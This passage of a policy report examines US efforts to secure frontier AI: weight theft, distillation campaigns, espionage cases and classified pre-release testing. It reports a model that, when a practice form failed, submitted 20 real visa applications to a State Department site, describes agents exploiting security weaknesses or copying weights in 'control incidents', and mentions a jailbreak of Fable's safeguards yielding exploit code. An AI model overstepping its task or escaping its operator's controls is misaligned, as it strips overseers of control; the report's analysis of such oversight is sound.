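| Reach the weights | Isolated vault, two-person control | Has a plausible reason to ask, and deceives or recruits the second person |
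| Read the weights | Encryption, with keys in a hardware module | Has permission to load the model, which decrypts them |
| Copy them out | Restricted connections, limits on outbound data | Carries out a drive or uses an approved transfer route |
| Avoid detection | Logs, alerts, behavior analytics | Knows which activity looks normal |

Encryption protects model weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls that computer may be able to copy the weights from its memory without obtaining the key. An outsider who takes over an authorized engineer's account has much the same opportunity.

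Two-person control is probably the best of these defenses against a lone insider, but it depends on the second person paying attention. An engineer who approves twenty routine requests a day may not look closely at the next one. Logs have a similar weakness if the people whose work they record can edit them, which is one reason to keep them on storage where nobody can alter them.

These measures do little to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes another set of five security levels. A researcher could pass on some training methods in a brief conversation, which limits on network traffic would not prevent. But a rival would still need to do its own training, so stolen ideas are less immediately useful than a copy of the weights.

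### When an AI agent breaks the rules

An AI agent, a system that can use software tools and take actions by itself, has some of an insider's advantages. It may already have an account, access to code and permission to run programs. On October 16, 2026, NIST released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, guidance from CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the NSA and CISA on agents that go beyond their instructions. The NSA announced it four days later. It is primarily for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so this time frontier developers are the main audience.

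The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not the operator spelled them out. Those limits may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. An incident can occur entirely inside a company. A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

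*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case that seems to fit the definition. Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

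The agencies do not count actions that an attacker causes as control incidents. If a foreign hacker hides instructions in a web page and tricks an agent into sending out a company's weights, the agencies count this as an instructed action. If the agent copies the weights with no such prompting, it is a control incident. The company may not know for some time which has happened, but it needs to stop the transfer in either case.

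The ten practices follow the order in which a company would deal with an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and apply technical controls. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut down unwanted activity. |
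| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Under the first practice, companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to cut agents off quickly. They should give particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in the companies' security. A capable agent trying to finish its task may soon exploit a careless setting that a human employee would never notice.

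The second practice covers drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and criteria for judging an incident's severity. The agencies have not settled on a severity scale and list it as future work, so for now a company has a lot of freedom to decide that an unwanted action was not "significant".

The NSA "strongly" encourages organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, but all of the practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. By contrast, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

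### Can voluntary advice stop a state?

A skeptic would say that a determined state can breach companies that merely follow advice. Even organizations that spent heavily on security have lost secrets or suffered sabotage. RAND cites Iran's nuclear program, Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

Companies also have less reason to pay for security than the public has to want it. A developer loses business if a rival copies its model, but if a foreign service uses the stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. Strict controls also slow research, and a company that adopts them may fear falling behind competitors that don't.

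Most thieves do not run billion-dollar operations, and RAND found that even the most advanced states mount their most elaborate attacks infrequently. Secure logins, isolated storage and two-person control should stop many lower-budget attempts, including some by states. These measures can also push states toward methods that are more likely to be exposed, such as recruiting an employee.

Outsiders can easily overstate how much an attack costs the attacker. They might estimate that a way to break into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less, so it may be quite willing to use it against an AI company.

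Making the advice compulsory would not be enough either. Power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure already must meet security requirements, yet the US intelligence community estimated that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt some of their systems. RAND concluded that neither the requirements nor the resources in those sectors were enough to reliably keep foreign states out.

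Inspections could make more difference than a longer list of recommendations, because a company can say it follows the NSA's advice without having to let anyone check. The Defense Department's planned security standards for its AI contracts would partly address this, but they would not cover developers that sell nothing to the military. The standards must address insider threats and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

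No company seems likely to reach RAND's security level 5 on published advice alone, but the advice can do a lot of good at the lower levels. The NSA could improve it by saying which attackers each measure should stop. The agency has presumably seen many of the state attacks that RAND's experts could not describe in public. It could give details of these attacks to AI company staff with security clearances and publish a ranking of the defenses for everyone else.

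## Work with AI companies against foreign theft

An AI company can see suspicious activity on its own network, but it often can't tell who is behind it or what they plan to do next. The NSA may be able to find out by intercepting a foreign government's communications, which a company's security consultants can't legally do. It may learn, for example, that a foreign intelligence service has picked out an engineer to bribe, or has broken into a supplier that several AI companies share. It could then warn the companies before they lose anything.

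On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American AI labs' "models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It said it was working with the labs to defend against this, but the published extracts name no companies, foreign services or incidents. The NSA also had a reason to stress its helpfulness. The statement appeared to respond to reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

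### The partnerships in NSPM-11

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House gave the AI Security Center and other agencies until October 3, 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies. It listed activities that the partnerships "may include", so the agencies could meet the deadline without doing any particular one. The memorandum does not specify the partnerships' terms.

| Activity | What the company would give | What it would get | Public record since October 3 |
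|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Reports of odd accounts, break-ins and approaches to staff | Warnings about who is targeting it and how | The NSA says it is helping labs defend against foreign services |
| Joint red-team exercises | Access for testers who play the attacker | A list of weaknesses that a state could exploit | Nothing specific |
| Staff vetting | Names and personal details of employees | Checks against records it cannot see | Nothing specific |
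| Joint security research | Researchers, models and computing | Expertise and knowledge of secret attacks | The NSA says it is "advancing research" while working with labs |
| Data-center security | Building plans, network designs and site visits | Advice on physical and cyber defenses | Nothing specific |

The White House also offered technical support like the support defense suppliers receive. The NSA already provides those suppliers with free services, including one that blocks connections to known malicious websites.

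Red-team exercises could be especially useful, because the NSA knows how a well-funded state breaks into a network. But the agency may not want to use its best methods, since the company would want to fix any secret software flaw the testers exploited. A company that passed would therefore not know whether it could withstand the NSA's foreign counterparts.

The NSA's threat intelligence depends on what the agency has intercepted. A foreign service that plans an operation carefully and in person may leave little to intercept, so a company should not assume it is safe because the NSA hasn't warned it.

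### The distillation advisory

The agencies' most detailed public warning to AI companies concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had done this to their models, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. Anthropic blamed Chinese labs for 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could easily reach, so a company that checks accounts one at a time may see nothing wrong.

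In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share information about foreign distillation attempts with companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A Lawfare article doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company.

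| Company | Period alleged | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Reasoning and specialist skills, such as legal work, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3 and GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering and customer service skills for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
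| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

According to the agencies, the companies simultaneously sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that automatically hide users' identities. They also used "transfer stations", gray-market proxies that get around the American developers' ban on users in China. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, which kept costs down.

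SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes further allegations that DeepSeek got models to write out their step-by-step reasoning, although the developers restrict access to it. The reasoning is valuable because it can teach another model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. MiniMax allegedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that it had the accounts and software ready.

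The agencies concluded that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, but the figures they published don't prove this. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. But a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a model late in training, so the share alone doesn't show how important distillation is.

The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, or the agencies might have made a mistake, but either way the list does not explain R1's success.

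The American developers could see from their logs what someone asked, but not which Chinese model the answers helped to train. If the agencies learned that from intelligence, they had information that a company cannot get alone. The agencies were vaguer about the Chinese government, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government had directed or coordinated the campaigns.

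### The advised countermeasures

The agencies recommended that companies look for unusual behavior across accounts, such as subscriptions used far more than normal, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

They also advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. For example, a company could give less detailed reasoning or take a different correct route to the answer. It would not tell the suspect, who could otherwise switch accounts. It should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

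This could harm innocent customers. A hospital running thousands of similar records through a model might look like a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. The method may also be less effective because the agencies reported that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect. A company would have to degrade its answers enough to spoil the training without failing those tests.

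The agencies' third recommendation was that developers, cloud providers and resellers share what they see. This makes sense when one distiller spreads its requests over many services, but the developers are competitors. SecureWorld also pointed out that the agencies did not say who would organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. The NSA could partly fill this gap by collecting reports from each company and telling the others which patterns to look for.

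### China's reply

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI progress to technological self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, from the Associated Press. The commerce ministry said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

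The commerce ministry is right about the technique, and the agencies had said much the same in their advisory. The agencies objected to disguised accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry did not address in its defense. But breaking a company's terms of use is not the same as espionage and need not involve a state, though the word "malicious" makes the two easier to confuse.

### Why distillation needs different defenses

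Someone who steals model weights gets an exact copy of the model, including abilities they did not know it had, while a distiller gets an imitation of the abilities it asked about and has to start again when the developer releases a better model. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios has argued that distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. A developer that catches a distiller before it finishes can cut it off, though the distiller keeps the answers it already has.

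The vaults, encryption and two-person control that protect weights do nothing against distillation. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because ten billion tokens of English text take up only roughly 40 gigabytes, about a twenty-fifth of a one-terabyte model, and leave as ordinary answers to customers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies wanted developers to treat those answers as a possible route for theft. But withholding answers, unlike locking up weights, loses a developer sales.

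### Espionage cases

The best-known recent case involved alleged eavesdropping, not weights or distillation. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

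OpenAI staff had found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It had apparently been there for two days. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he wasn't authorized to attend meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government.

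Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reported that agents arrested him days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer said he "came to the US with a dream", according to Combs's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

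These are allegations, and the charge does not require prosecutors to prove that he worked for a foreign state. As of October 24, investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, and there was no report that any information had reached Saudi officials, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding had also founded an AI company in China and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government.

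The judge nevertheless set aside the espionage convictions, leaving the trade-secret convictions in place. He found that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period, Business Today (2026) reported. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Intelligence agencies can sometimes supply evidence of a foreign government's role, but using it in open court may expose how they got it.

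The inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia is less clearly about espionage. Congress has been investigating the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed whom some people suspect of spying for China. *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says he told House committee chairs that he had never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her, a warning that officials give to someone a foreign service may be targeting. The report also says the FBI had found no intelligence showing she was a Chinese officer or asset.

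Huang later told the Senate under oath that he had no evidence she was a spy, but he conceded that Nvidia's chips had probably been smuggled into China, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). His account deserves some caution because Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted him on at least one point, according to the headline of PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). If he is right about the briefing, the agencies either had nothing to warn him about or failed to warn him.

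### Vetting staff

Because insiders are an obvious risk, help with vetting may be the most valuable item on the White House's list, though it is also the most delicate. The White House did not say what the help would involve. The agencies could teach a company's security staff what to look for, or check employees' names against intelligence records.

Name checks could put a company in a difficult position. If an agency said that an engineer was a concern but that the reasons were classified, the company would have to decide whether to move or dismiss her without seeing the evidence, and she would have no chance to answer it. If the agency said nothing, the company might keep giving her access to its most valuable secrets.

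Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Some have relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. But most have done nothing wrong, and a company that treated them all as suspects would lose people it needs. Federal law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. American-born employees can sell secrets too, and a check at hiring will miss anyone whom a foreign service recruits later.

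Requiring security clearances would be a much blunter solution, because the government normally grants them only to citizens. Reuters reported in December that the NSA was considering such a requirement for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to The Straits Times. A wider requirement would bar many researchers from their own projects.

The NSA's warnings are also harder for companies to use when their staff lack security clearances. The agencies can avoid this problem by removing classified details. They marked the distillation advisory for sharing without restriction, so anyone can read it, including engineers without clearances and the companies accused in it.

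### Trust and the FBI

A company may hesitate to give information to an agency that also spies. Reports about suspected distillers could include customers' private conversations, unless the company sends only account details and traffic patterns. Foreign customers might leave a developer they thought was too close to the NSA. DiMolfetta reported in August that the agency had said it wanted access to "all" AI models, which probably won't ease these concerns.

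In NSPM-11, the White House listed threat intelligence sharing among the possible grounds for a temporary exception to its rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies. A company in a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military uses its models could therefore still receive warnings about foreign spies.

A company that suspects a spy on its staff should usually call the FBI, which investigates espionage inside the United States and can make arrests. The NSA can do neither, though it may have intelligence the FBI needs. Yet the White House did not name the FBI among the agencies that are to form the section 4(c) partnerships. Another part of the memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" ties between AI companies and agencies including the FBI, ODNI and the National Cyber Director's office, according to Government Executive (2026).

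A developer might hear from several agencies about the same threat, or send one agency a report that never reaches the others. The White House told the agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". As of October 2026, CISA, which co-signed the distillation advisory, was not on the federal AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A small developer with two security staff would benefit more from one phone number that reached all of these agencies than from a separate partnership with each.

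## Classified testing of American models

Companies that work with the NSA against foreign spies mostly share information. Early access to the models themselves is more valuable, and President Trump asked for it in section 3 of Executive Order 14409 so that the government could learn how well the models can hack. He gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design a classified test and a voluntary scheme for sharing models that cross the test's threshold.

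An imaginary model called Heron illustrates how classified testing should work. In early 2027, its American developer has nearly finished it and plans to give it to a few banks and power companies on March 31, then sell it to everyone in May.

### The test and the label

As they design the test, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security must consult the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the commerce secretary.

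The test should measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define. Testers might give Heron a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it could find the flaw and write code to exploit it. They might also put Heron in a simulated company network and see how far it got. The NSA has not described its tests, so these are guesses.

The result could depend on whether the testers switch off the model's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two should score about the same with the safeguards off, but Fable might fall below a threshold that Mythos passes if they are left on. The order refers only to the capabilities of "AI models", so it is unclear whether the NSA would label the underlying model or each product built from it.

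Heron's developer can ask the government during development whether the model qualifies. The NSA would need to run Heron to answer, but the order sets terms of access only for models that already have the label. The developer would presumably have to negotiate separate terms for this first test, and might not know whether that time counted toward the later 30-day limit.

The NSA director then decides whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The Federal Register text requires him to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but not the Treasury or Commerce. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, therefore has a say in designing the test but no guaranteed say in whether Heron passes the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that an intelligence agency makes this decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

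If Heron scores below the threshold, its developer has nothing more to do under the scheme. If it scores above, the developer may offer the government access before anyone else gets the model.

### Thirty days

The government may have access to Heron for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". If the partner release is on March 31, the window would open on March 1. The 30 days are counted back from the partner release, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release, which for Heron is not until May. The order sets no minimum, so the developer could offer a week of access.

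During this time the government must protect the model with "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. These rules matter because the developer's security cannot protect a copy of Heron on a government computer.

The May draft of the order set the limit at 90 days, so the window for Heron would have opened on December 31. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition. He called the shorter limit a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

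Sacks has a point, since a developer can let the government test a model while its own staff finish their checks. But the plan leaves little time for repairs. If the NSA found a serious problem with Heron on March 25, the developer would have to fix it within six days or postpone the partner release.

The other notable change added a cabinet member to the process. The May draft required consultation with the director of NIST, while the signed order names the commerce secretary, acting through that director. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because the government would still set the standard for covered models.

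### Choosing trusted partners

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and help protect critical infrastructure. A power company that gets Heron in March can use it to find and fix flaws in its systems before an attacker can buy the same model in May.

Early access is also worth money, because a bank that gets Heron two months before its rivals may use it for much more than security. The developer might want to favor its largest customers, while the government might prefer a small water utility that could never pay full price. The order doesn't specify whose choice prevails if they disagree.

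The Federation of American Scientists criticized the lack of public criteria for trusted partners and proposed that NIST write some, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does. This seems sensible, and NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified test.

### What happens if the developer refuses

Heron's developer can refuse at any stage. It can decline to submit the model for testing, which may leave the NSA with little to test until Heron goes on sale. It can accept the test and then withhold the 30 days of access. It can also give the government access, hear its objections and release the model anyway.

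*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concludes that the developer could apparently go ahead if the 30 days ran out before the government had finished, or while the two sides still disagreed about a repair. It adds that the developer might fear legal and financial consequences for doing so.

Section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it leaves in place any powers officials have under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not address export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. If Heron's developer turned down the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department might still try to require a license before foreigners could use the model.

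### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

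Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the same demonstration.

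If Anthropic is right, shutting off Fable kept very little from attackers. But the company had an interest in that conclusion, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern, so the public has mostly one side's account of the evidence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute, but that this directive did not meet that standard.

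The government seems to have tried persuasion first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. The Brennan Center noted suspicions that the dispute had influenced the directive, though the administration's allies denied this.

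The legal basis was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services. The letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Yet the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

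On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated system that screens requests and answers. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had just restricted the models, so its reported view of the old safeguards makes the original directive harder to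 understand.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It would assign technical staff to work with government testers, provide computing power, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and the company said it had been working with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks. But Anthropic also had good reason to make generous commitments, because it had just lost its best product for more than two weeks.

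The episode is little evidence of how well the classified test works, because the test did not yet exist. It does show that the government can restrict a model by other means when a developer resists. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta, which was awkward because Trump had put the agency at the center of his testing scheme.

### The framework since August

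A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) called the document a draft and said it was unclear whether the work was complete.

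The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, so a company can support it without submitting any particular model. There is no public list of participants.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the best description of the framework, citing unnamed people briefed on the meetings. This description differs from the published order in several ways.

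| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify | Those that pass a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| When to involve the government | While the model is under development, if the company wishes | Preferably when it is close to public release |
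| Protection during testing | "Appropriate" requirements | Secure storage, limits on employee access, and detailed access logs |
| Who reviews the model | The NSA director decides on the label after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration |

Axios reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If "state-of-the-art" refers to general ability, a specialized hacking model might cross the order's threshold but still fall outside the framework.

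The preference for nearly finished models means testers would examine something close to what customers will get, whereas an early version might change a lot before release. But Heron's developer may already have booked advertising and promised delivery dates by then, so it would be more reluctant to make a major repair.

Many companies with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside the framework, and those that weren't invited to the meeting did not know what the framework contained. A small company whose next model turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking might not know whom to call or what it would have to hand over.

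It is also uncertain whether the scheme is fully running. The NSA has said it wants access to "all the models", but DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through its company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said later in August that the agency was having many conversations with frontier developers, but did not say whether any of them had given it an unreleased model.

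The government had seen some models early by then. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. On June 26, a developer that Mayer Brown did not name said it was releasing new models to trusted partners first, at the government's request. The developer was probably OpenAI, which, according to Forlini, worked closely with the government before GPT-5.6 debuted on July 9. These arrangements resemble the framework, but they came before it was finished.

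### Open-weight models

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. If the NSA finds after Heron's release that it is dangerous, the developer can change its safeguards or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this to copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release would be more useful for open-weight models.

The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, but this would not prevent voluntary testing beforehand. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open-weight models.

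The administration has a competing aim. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. An American developer might worry that a month of testing would give an advantage to Chinese developers, who already offer capable open models at low cost.

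A voluntary American scheme would do little about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The NSA can test those companies' models without permission once they are available to download, but by then everyone else can download them too. That is not a good reason to leave out American open-weight models, whose developers might well cooperate.

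### The label and the secret test

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the order. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label", he wrote. The NSA can designate Heron a covered frontier model using a test that Heron's developer cannot see or challenge. The order provides no appeal and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

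Koopman is right about models that the NSA can already use. His objection is weaker for an unreleased model, because the developer can withhold it and the order attaches no penalty to the label. But if Commerce officials treated the label as a reason for export controls, Heron's developer could lose most of its foreign customers. The company would then have a strong reason to find out whether the NSA had made a mistake.

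There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government might learn which attacks most worried the NSA. The case for hiding the rest of the framework is much weaker, because officials could publish the rules on eligibility, data protection and trusted partners without revealing the questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

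Cairncross defended a looser approach. He argued that formal regulation would badly harm the industry and that AI moves so fast that the rules would be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government could exchange information and respond quickly. BGR also considered the voluntary framework a workable starting point, but reported that the industry still feared the framework would become mandatory.

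Cairncross's argument supports changing the tests often, which officials could do within a stable set of rules. For example, a deadline for telling a developer its result and a right to ask for a second test would still apply when a better model appeared.

The Brennan Center was more concerned about whether the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had avoided deep cuts but lost senior leaders in what the center called a politically motivated purge. The Treasury knows a lot about threats to banks but, in the center's view, lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. These problems would tend to leave even more of the technical work to the NSA, and fewer people elsewhere could question its conclusions.

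The center also worried about who else might influence the decisions. Sacks had left his White House post in March but reportedly still helped stop the May draft. A developer unhappy with the NSA's findings might complain to the president, and some developers had donated to Trump or his projects. The center wanted Congress to set testing standards and fund an independent testing body.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more modest remedy that would not need a new agency. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. The assessors would check the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centers are financially independent of AI developers but depend on the government,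 and several work for the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

### Reports of models held back

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, 2026, suggested that the testing was stricter than the published order implied. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He also covered a government request that companies pause some work related to encryption.

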